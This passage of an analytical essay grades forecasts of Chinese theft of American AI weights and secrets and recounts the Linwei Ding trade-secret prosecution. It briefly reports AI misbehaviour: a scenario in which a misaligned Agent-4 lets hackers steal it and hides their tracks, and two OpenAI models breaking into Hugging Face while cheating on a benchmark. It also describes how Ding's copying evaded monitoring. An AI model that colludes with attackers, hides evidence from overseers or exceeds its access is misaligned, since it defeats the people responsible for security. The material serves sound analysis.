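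The doubters' strongest evidence is the work of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Harris and Harris credit three simple techniques in its V3 model with making training more than ten times as efficient. The techniques do show how valuable a compact idea can be, as Harris and Harris argue, but DeepSeek published all three. If a Chinese company can produce such ideas and give them away, China could plausibly keep up without theft, and Aschenbrenner's view that unprotected secrets were "probably the most likely way" looks weaker. Harris and Harris also call Chinese labs genuine contenders "even absent espionage".

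### Why a leak of ideas is so hard to score

According to Edouard Harris, a security official at one lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own work. The Harris brothers were baffled that anyone would expect thieves to show off what they had stolen. They were right that this reasoning can miss a theft, and it can also lead someone to suspect a theft that never happened. Chinese models have since come much closer to American ones, which the official would now have to treat as a sign of theft, although papers, distillation and good engineering could also explain it.

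Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next big advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering, and kept the details secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper on how to train one. A Chinese company therefore had something very like the predicted breakthrough within eight months of the essay. DeepSeek might have learned the method from a spy or a talkative engineer, invented it independently, or worked backwards from what o1 could do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as their example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, in contrast to training tricks that leave no visible sign.

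The timing of a Chinese company's adoption of a secret American method is weak evidence of a leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company has a 90 percent chance of starting to use the method within a year of its discovery if it leaked, and a 60 percent chance if it did not, since the company might find it independently. An observer who began at even odds and then saw the company use the method within that year should put the probability of a leak at only 60 percent. A matching file of weights would be much stronger evidence. Two separate training runs would practically never produce the same billions of numbers, so the file would almost certainly have been copied.

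This kind of leak also usually leaves no trace at the source. Logs can record the time and bandwidth used to move a terabyte, but not a conversation over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list one countermeasure that might help, the canary trap, in which a lab plants false information and waits for it to surface. For example, a lab could put a different unusual constant in each copy of a training recipe and watch for one of them in a foreign paper. This would catch only leaks of documents, and a lab that caught one might not announce it.

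The forecast's wording makes it even harder to judge. Nobody can say for certain which breakthroughs are the "key" ones until AGI exists. Aschenbrenner also didn't say whether a method has leaked to the Communist Party if an engineer takes it to a private company in Hangzhou.

### Scores and verdicts

Other people have graded the essay. *How did Leo do* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to check its main claims against the evidence as of March 2026, three months before the window for leaks closed. One commenter thought Aschenbrenner had done well for someone who made such specific predictions, except perhaps about a race with China. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* shows how much a grade depends on how a claim is read. It accepts that the most advanced models are still proprietary, as the essay predicted, but grades a broader version of the claim because the essay's case for treating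 weights as state secrets depends on that version. Dubach objects in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's libertarianism is incompatible with a state-run AI project. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is a kind of self-assessment, but its returns depend on the market for AI and would look the same whether or not secrets had leaked.

| Claim | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: key AGI breakthroughs leak to China by June 2026 | Cannot be judged | The date has passed, but a leak could easily have gone unseen |
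| Aschenbrenner: weights will not be safe even from North Korea when AGI arrives | Not yet due | It depends on security at that time |
| Aschenbrenner: the leak will be the security establishment's greatest regret of the decade | Not yet due | The decade has three years to run |
| Andreessen: China had fully penetrated every lab by March 2024 | Cannot be judged | He offered an assumption and no evidence |
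| Harris and colleagues: attempts to steal models would probably succeed | Cannot be judged | Weak defences support it, but no public case has tested it |
| Harris and Harris: states were regularly stealing leading weights by early 2024 | Cannot be judged | It rests on unnamed insiders |
| Harris and Harris: China knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets | Cannot be judged | It is a planning assumption that nothing observable could refute |

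Some valuable unpublished method very probably reached someone in China between June 2024 and June 2026, given that many people knew such methods and talked freely. It is unclear whether Chinese intelligence obtained a breakthrough that China would otherwise have lacked for years. Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads is the least likely of these claims, since it would require a complete and continuous operation against every lab at once, with no publicly confirmed discovery of the operation in more than two and a half years.

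## AI 2027's prediction of a Chinese theft in February 2027, and other numerical forecasts

Aschenbrenner gave a date for leaked ideas but not for stolen weights. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published ten months after his essay, in April 2025, dates the theft of weights to February 2027. In its month-by-month scenario, which runs to the end of 2027, China steals the weights of the best American model. The five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who is, like Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who led the all-time rankings of a RAND forecasting programme. Romeo Dean wrote the security supplement, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the draft as a story. They call the leading American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent to avoid singling out real companies.

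### How the theft unfolds

By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership decides to nationalise AI research. Companies begin pooling their methods, data and chips, and most new chips go to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese spies have long been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. Now the intelligence agencies prepare to steal the weights, a much bigger operation. They think they can do it, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leadership must choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one while OpenBrain's defences improve.

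China waits before attempting a theft. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research on algorithms, and decides not to release it. In February the company shows the model to the US government, which adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but too late to prevent the theft. Early one morning an AI agent that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late.

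The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has put 40 percent of its AI computing power at the guarded site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent has trained Agent-2 further and is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six. It still advances at only about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips.

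AI 2027 makes all four claims that a prediction of weight theft can make, but the spread of capability it describes is fairly modest. DeepCent gains perhaps four months after the theft, and some of that may come from nationalisation rather than the stolen model.

### How far the authors meant it as a forecast

*AI 2027* calls its scenario a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, but also says that the scenario is one of many possible futures. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the research supplements made it more than a "cool story".

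AI 2027 gave no probability for the theft, and even a best-guess scenario can be unlikely as a whole. If a scenario has five uncertain steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of happening as written if the earlier steps did, the whole scenario has about a 17 percent chance.

The month deserves even less weight. When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also describe their forecasts through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because those mostly extend existing trends, and the theft falls after that period, in February 2027. A looser reading is that China will steal the leading American weights around the time AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically. That prediction could still be right if no theft happens in February, but it is also much harder to prove wrong.

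Even with a date, the prediction may be hard to check. OpenBrain tells the White House about the theft, but the February entry includes no public announcement. If everything happened as written, outsiders might see only side effects, such as intelligence officers working at an AI company and more warships near Taiwan.

### Why China steals only one model

In the scenario, China never gets the weights of OpenBrain's later, more powerful models, Agent-3 and Agent-4. AI 2027 calls another theft very plausible and describes the decision to include only one as close to a toss-up. It argues that OpenBrain and the US security agencies could quickly and cheaply make a second theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China would also have less to gain, since it would be only two or three months behind by then.

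In AI 2027, OpenBrain's main defense is to limit outgoing data. It closes many of the fast connections out of its data centers, so a thief would need more than three months to get out a copy of Agent-3, which takes up about 10 terabytes.

Limiting how fast data can leave works only if the file is large. If 10 terabytes would take three months to copy out, a file the size of Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, would take two weeks. One researcher who commented on the draft before publication has since become less optimistic about such limits. Developers have tended towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, and a thief might be able to compress the stolen files. On this view, China would probably have stolen a later model as well.

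### Dean's forecast of security levels and spies

Dean's supplement splits RAND's scale in two, with one set of levels for weights and another for algorithmic secrets. The levels for weights use the 95 percent standard described earlier. For algorithmic secrets, an attacker succeeds by getting more than one of the ten most valuable kilobytes of the past month's research. Dean also estimated how many employees would have access to a substantial share of the newest secrets, and how many of those would be compromised, meaning actively leaking to the other side as spies or under coercion.

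| Forecast | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent's level for weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised staff among them | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

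Dean expected American companies to stay at security level 2 for weights through 2025 because about 1,000 employees worked with the weights, which made insiders hard to stop. The companies also had little reason to restrict that access while DeepSeek was publishing models close to theirs. He expected that in 2026 the American models would become useful enough in AI research to make a six-month lead worth protecting, and the companies would limit the fast connections out of their data centers. They would reach level 4 only after the theft, when the government stepped in. Dean estimated that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5.

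The forecast starts with 0.5 percent of staff compromised, roughly the share of spies that Dean estimated among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. The share rises to 1 percent by the end of 2026 as China takes more interest. One wartime project is weak evidence for how many staff are compromised at software companies.

A small poll provides a rough check on Dean's starting figure. In January 2025, Dean asked ten participants in a forecasting session about a US government project with 200 top AI researchers, selected to keep spies out. They gave a 51 percent chance that the project would still include at least one foreign spy or coerced person. If every researcher carries the same independent risk, that is about 0.36 percent each, not far from Dean's figure. At that rate, a company with 2,000 such employees would almost certainly have at least one spy or coerced person.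 But someone who can pass on ideas can't necessarily copy the weights, and the real number of compromised employees is not public.

### What has fallen due by December 2026

Dean's forecast of level 3 for weights was close. Dean estimated 3.3 for the leader, and the December 2026 security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic also lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among its controls, as Dean expected. But nobody has shown that either company would defeat 95 percent of level-3 attacks. Anthropic's standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, who were Dean's main reason for placing companies at level 2. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, still spoke of a "grad student lab" security culture. A strict judge could therefore keep both companies at level 2.

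The forecast for 2025 is harder to check. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, frontier labs were not protected against states that made them a priority target, but that would be true at any level below 5. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered some routes to stealing secrets open even to amateurs, so level 2 was probably too optimistic for secrets.

China's lag has been about as long as AI 2027 predicted, at least among released models. In the summer of 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair proxy for the gap between the countries, although American companies may have stronger unreleased models. Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors catastrophic risks, gave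 a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable by March 2027. Fable was already in use in the summer of 2026, so their forecast is compatible with a lag of six months or somewhat more.

AI 2027 overestimated how far open models lag. In 2025 Alexander wrote that the best open models were a year or two behind and would remain so in the scenario. A year later he wrote that the gap had been about six months for several years. The shorter gap weakens the motive for theft in the scenario.

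The scenario's clearest miss is its prediction that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research. The play-money betting site Manifold included nationalisation by the end of 2026 in its question *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025). Traders gave it a 13 percent chance in October 2025, when the question had 44 participants, and 9 percent in March 2026, when it had 61. In April 2026, a forecaster who had worked on the scenario's timelines wrote in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that China had been "noticeably absent" from events up to then.

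China was more prominent by July, but not in the way AI 2027 had imagined. Moonshot published the weights of K3, its best model, which left them with no security, whereas Dean expected the leading Chinese company to reach level 3 by December. China would also have struggled to hide a merger of its main AI companies or the largest computing site in the world.

| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Leading American companies at level 2 for weights in 2025 | Cannot be judged |
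| Leading American companies at level 3 for weights by December 2026 | Borne out, approximately |
| China about six months behind in mid-2026 | Borne out for released models |
| Best open-weight models one to two years behind | Not borne out |
| China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | Not borne out |
| Leading Chinese company at level 3 for weights by December 2026 | Not borne out |
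| China steals the leading American model in February 2027 | Not yet due |

### Whether the date still stands

Kokotajlo and Lifland found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario. They did not give the theft a new date, but at that pace it would come 34 months after the scenario's publication instead of 22, in about February 2028. They became more bullish again in April 2026, when both moved their estimates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, according to FutureSearch.

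The scenario's predictions about hacking have held up better. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent scorecard, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track in April 2026. It noted that the risks were arriving before many of the general capabilities expected to produce them. Anthropic had just reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The scorecard compares this ability to Agent-2's and counts it as roughly a year early. In the scenario, US officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. If Chinese leaders see such models the same way, they already have a motive to steal one, even if automated AI research comes later.

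Kokotajlo and Lifland also found that the top American companies were within two months of one another, while the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. When companies are this close, a thief could choose the least secure one and still get a model nearly as good as the others.

Steven Veld explored this closer race in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In the scenario, China has spies in each of the leading American companies and still steals Agent-2 in the first four months of 2027. In October it also steals Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work and has developed aims that conflict with the company's. Agent-4 lets the hackers succeed and covers their tracks, and OpenBrain does not notice. Veld kept the original timeline to study the effect of other changes, so the repeated date adds no support to the original estimate.

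### The poll of security professionals

Dean's larger poll took place at an AI security workshop in Berkeley on November 16, 2024. Of the 30 participants, 27 answered. Twenty-one agreed that a state actor would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78 percent is the share of respondents who agreed, not the group's estimate of the probability. Someone who thinks a theft has a 60 percent chance and someone who thinks it has a 95 percent chance can both agree that it will most likely happen. Suppose the neutral respondents had 50 percent in mind and the two who disagreed had 20 percent. The group's average would then be about 56 percent if everyone who agreed had 60 percent in mind, and about 83 percent if they all had 95 percent in mind.

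People who attend such a workshop probably know more about AI security than most forecasters, but they are also likely to be more worried about it. The statement doesn't specify a country, and it would be true even if the theft never became public. The prediction's deadline is still three years away.

Seventeen of the same group of 27 agreed that no company would successfully protect its weights at level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that the government could get an entire AI project to that level within six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion.

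In the January 2025 session, the ten participants gave a 47 percent chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Dean raised this estimate for the scenario because the government would already be watching AI companies closely. Without that adjustment, the quick discovery of the theft in February 2027 would be slightly less likely than not, even if the theft occurred.

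### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms publish rules for settling each question, which makes their predictions easier to score. In May 2026 the most useful of these questions was Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce …*, which closes at the end of the year. It resolves yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The attack must have happened after the question opened. Thefts by non-state attackers count, as do thefts of models other than the company's best, but thefts that the company keeps secret do not.

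On May 9, 2026, the market, with 36 traders, gave this a 41 percent chance. That was very high, since spread evenly over the rest of the year it implies a risk of nearly 7 percent a month. If that continued, a disclosed theft by the end of 2029 would be about 95 percent likely. Two accounts marked as bots bet against it, with estimates of 18 and about 25 percent. One pointed out that a company would have to lose weights, rather than code or data, and then choose to disclose the loss. It also cited Dean's supplement as a reason to expect a theft in 2027 rather than 2026, so these forecasts are not independent of AI 2027. Very little play money was involved, and a single bet of 78 units moved the price from 43 to 40 percent. With less than four weeks left and no such disclosure, the question will probably resolve as no.

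Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights …* has much stricter rules. The developer must have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained the model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Someone must confirm that the weights left the company. A government, the victim, a major security firm or a newspaper investigation must then blame Russian actors specifically, and some of these sources need corroboration. Both the theft and the attribution must come before 2030. A partly trained version counts if at least 70 percent of its training is complete, whereas Dean's poll did not specify whether such versions count. The question's creator argues that Russia has a special motive because it cannot make its own AI chips and could use its limited supply to run a stolen model instead of training one.

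The market stood at 50 percent in December 2025, but only three people had traded. New yes-or-no markets on Manifold usually start at 50 percent, so this figure contains almost no information.

On Metaculus, where members submit probabilities instead of trading, *Will the model weights of any AI system …* concerns whether weights from a frontier lab will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. It could resolve yes without any state involvement, for example if an employee posted a model online out of spite. The question had six forecasters in December 2024, too few for a meaningful crowd estimate.

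Questions about particular models or incidents have attracted more forecasters, who have given lower probabilities. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model …* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta, would be leaked or hacked before 2023. Neither happened, although Meta's LLaMA leaked about two months after the deadline.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. On September 9, the 14 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 …* (2026) gave a 7 percent chance that someone would confirm that the models had taken any OpenAI weights with them. Confirmation would show that weights could get out, but not that a state had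 stolen them.

### How much twenty quiet months should change a forecast

Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster gave a 90 percent chance that a state would steal frontier weights by the end of 2029, and assumed the same risk every month. The chance of no theft in all 57 months is then 10 percent, so the chance of no theft in a single month is 0.1^(1/57), or about 96 percent. The monthly risk is therefore about 4 percent.

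By the end of November 2026, 20 of the 57 months had passed. The forecaster should have put the probability of no theft in that time at 0.1^(20/57), or about 45 percent. So even for someone this worried, seeing no theft so far is only slightly more surprising than a coin landing heads.

Twenty months without news of a theft should still shift people's views slightly. Another forecaster, who gave only a 10 percent chance of a theft by the end of 2029, would have put the probability of no theft in those months at 96 percent. Someone who originally found the two forecasters equally credible should now put about 68 percent on the one who thought a theft less likely. This assumes they would have heard about a theft, which is doubtful.

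The result also depends on the assumption that the risk is constant. Most people who predict a theft expect the risk to rise, because models are becoming more valuable and governments are paying more attention to them. If China thinks it will get only one good chance, as in AI 2027, it has a reason to wait for a better model. The table shows the result for the same 90 percent forecast if the monthly risk changes steadily over the 57 months.

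| Monthly risk of theft | Chance of no theft in the first 20 months | Chance of a theft by the end of 2029, given none so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from zero | 75% | 87% |
| Stays constant | 45% | 78% |
| Falls steadily to zero | 26% | 62% |

When the risk rises steadily from zero, the cumulative risk grows with the square of time. The first 20 months are 35 percent of the period but account for only about 12 percent of the total risk, since (20/57)² is 0.12. The forecaster would have expected to see nothing by now and should lower the forecast only slightly, from 90 percent to 87 percent.

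The risk may also be falling, because developers have improved their security and open-weight models near the frontier make theft less rewarding. If those trends outweigh the growing value of the models, the past 20 months are more reassuring. But those months are not evidence against AI 2027, because in its scenario China has not stolen any weights by December 2026 either.

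## The prosecution of Linwei Ding for taking Google's AI chip secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was looking for a new career in China. Aschenbrenner cited his arrest as a sign that many other thefts were going undetected. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, but the theft convictions still stand.

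### How Ding took the files

In 2019, Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked for two American chip-design firms. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centers. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the machines, the software that controls them and the AI models they run.

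A recruiter put Ding in touch with six Chinese companies in 2021 and early 2022, with little success, according to the news magazine The Wire China. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Ding and the chairman spoke in May. On May 21 Ding began uploading Google's documents to a personal account, and in June Rongshu offered him the job at about $14,000 a month.

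Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them. He moved 129 files on the first day and continued at intervals until the spring of 2023. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that he had taken 1,255 documents by then, totaling about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors built their case on 105 of those documents.

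Ding knew that the material was confidential. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding answered that confidentiality rules covered the documents, but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job.

He spent nearly five months in China that winter and helped Rongshu look for investors, without telling Google. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for making thousands of AI chips work as a single supercomputer. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, accepted Zhisuan and later took a 7 percent stake. Prosecutors said that Ding's application named as a reference a Google vice president he had never met, with an email address Ding had created himself.

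### Why Google took nineteen months to notice

In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator then closed the case without learning about the earlier uploads.

Ding was in China during that call. He had given his badge to his intern, who scanned it at the office so that Ding would seem to be at work. The indictment describes an automatic alert for cases where an employee's badge and laptop appear in different places. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

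Ding resigned on December 26 and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7. A few days after he resigned, someone outside Google told the company that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. Google cut off his access, searched his records and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

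A Google security employee testified that copying the text into Notes had removed details, such as the author's name and the original folder, that the company's monitoring software used to spot suspicious transfers. Ding's transfers were also hard to spot because the software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, and the 129 files of May 21 made up about one in 46,000 of them. Google had the records, but nobody had a reason to read them until the tip arrived.

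Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft, which is true only of the 66 late files. Without the tip, Ding would probably have left the country with everything else.

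Without a special budget or hacking tools, Ding took more than a thousand confidential files from one of the world's richest technology companies and went unnoticed for over a year and a half. His case is much better evidence about insiders than the anonymous accounts that Harris and Harris collected, because both sides could challenge the evidence in court. It also fits RAND's decision to rank insiders with well-funded criminals.

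Ding gave himself away by advertising his experience at Google on a stage in Beijing. A thief who kept quiet might have escaped notice, but Ding's case provides little evidence of how many such thieves there are.

### What the files contained

Many of the secrets concerned Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that the company designs for AI and uses to train its Gemini models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists four main kinds of material:

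- the design and workings of TPUs and of the systems built around them
- Google's systems for connecting large numbers of GPUs
- software that lets the chips communicate and assigns work to thousands of them at once
- a custom network card, the SmartNIC, that moves data quickly between machines

Neither the charges nor the accounts of the trial mention model weights. Ding pasted material into a notes app, which would not work for a weight file. Even at a megabyte per page, 14,000 pages would come to 14 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the size of Kimi K3's weights. Because he moved so little data, a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him down, and Google's failure to notice the PDF files is weak evidence that it would miss a transfer of terabytes.

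Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the documents to replicate Google's system or even parts of it.

Novak's view is more convincing about the chips than about the software. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee, and it could not have manufactured a TPU. Ding's earlier plan with Rongshu's chairman was to buy Nvidia chips, and TPU designs would have been of little direct use with those. But a small team could have saved time by studying how Google coordinates thousands of chips, which was the problem Zhisuan proposed to solve.

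The theft is well established, but there is no public evidence that it spread AI capability to China. Prosecutors said that even the product in Ding's demonstration video was Google's technology, and they offered no evidence that he had sent the secret documents to anyone.

### Two offences with different tests

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed in March, charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft and did not accuse him of espionage. In February 2025, a grand jury expanded the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for every category of secret.

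The offences come from neighbouring sections of federal law. For both, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took trade secrets without permission. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must have value because it is secret. The offences differ in whom the defendant meant to benefit.

| | Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
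|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm | Intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent |
| Maximum for each count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Result for Ding | Convicted on seven counts | Convicted on seven counts, then acquitted by the judge |

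Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges before trial, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had not disclosed any secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports. Economic espionage requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and the benefit to the foreign government can be "reputational, strategic, or tactical" as well as financial.

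The name "economic espionage" is therefore misleading, because an engineer who stole a chip design on their own initiative to help a foreign ministry build a computer could be guilty of it even if the ministry had never heard of them. A conviction would show what the thief intended or knew, but prosecutors would need further evidence to show that a state had directed the theft.

When he let the charges go ahead, Chhabria already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than profit from an opportunity it offered. He allowed them because an internal memo said that Zhisuan was marketing its services to public universities and city governments.

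### The verdict and its partial reversal

The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. Prosecutors said Ding stole the files to enrich himself and to help state-controlled organisations reach their AI goals. The defence described them as personal notes on his work. Ding's lawyer said in closing that "he never used them, he never transferred them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

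The timing of the evidence was a problem for the espionage convictions. A defendant must have the criminal intent at the time of the crime, but Ding finished copying the files in the spring of 2023, and the best evidence of his interest in working with the Chinese state came from that autumn.

Ding had also downloaded the files from his personal account to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting state bodies. Prosecutors argued that this was another instance of the same crime. Chhabria doubted that someone could steal the same secrets again by moving them to another device. At a hearing in June, he added that the government had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

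The prosecutors also answered that Ding had planned to work with the state from the beginning. One of them, Casey Boome, said a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan "as far back as May 2022". Chhabria called it "a real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

On June 29 Chhabria upheld the theft counts in an order citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element of the crime (quoted in Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

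The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) say in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that the ruling shows how timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent to benefit a government. Chhabria also found the evidence from the autumn weak. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it trade secrets. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". If timing had been the only problem, the acquittal would reveal little about Ding's relations with the Chinese state, since prosecutors might have won by charging the December download separately.

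### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The punishment was light in either case, since the prison term is about a tenth of the maximum for a single count of theft.

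Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury's guilty verdict. To win, they would have to persuade a higher court that a reasonable jury could have convicted Ding of espionage on the trial evidence.

On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities: the firm that runs MiraclePlus, two of its investment funds, a company that one of those funds owns, and Zhisuan. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets.

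The Treasury's entry for one of the funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), blocks its property, restricts its loans from American banks, and prohibits transactions with it, except for imports of goods. Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The State Department imposed the sanctions two months after the acquittal, but they do not contradict it. The department can sanction a company that profits from a theft without convincing a jury or showing that a government was involved. It sanctioned a start-up and its investors, but no ministry or intelligence service.

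The case for including MiraclePlus is less obvious than the case for Zhisuan. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the incubator gave Zhisuan seed funding in return for its stake. But if prosecutors are right about the false reference, Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. Still, his slides at its event described Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it", which might have led a careful investor to ask how he planned to do that.

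### Whether the Chinese government was behind it

American officials described the case in much stronger terms after the jury's verdict. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The Justice Department said Ding had intended to benefit two entities controlled by that government by helping to develop a supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips.

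The officials could cite Ding's contacts with Chinese state bodies. In November 2023 Ding reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to co-invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan. His list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a think tank under China's industry ministry. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. If Zhisuan had succeeded, Chinese state bodies might well have used technology derived from Google's designs, whatever Ding's motives were.

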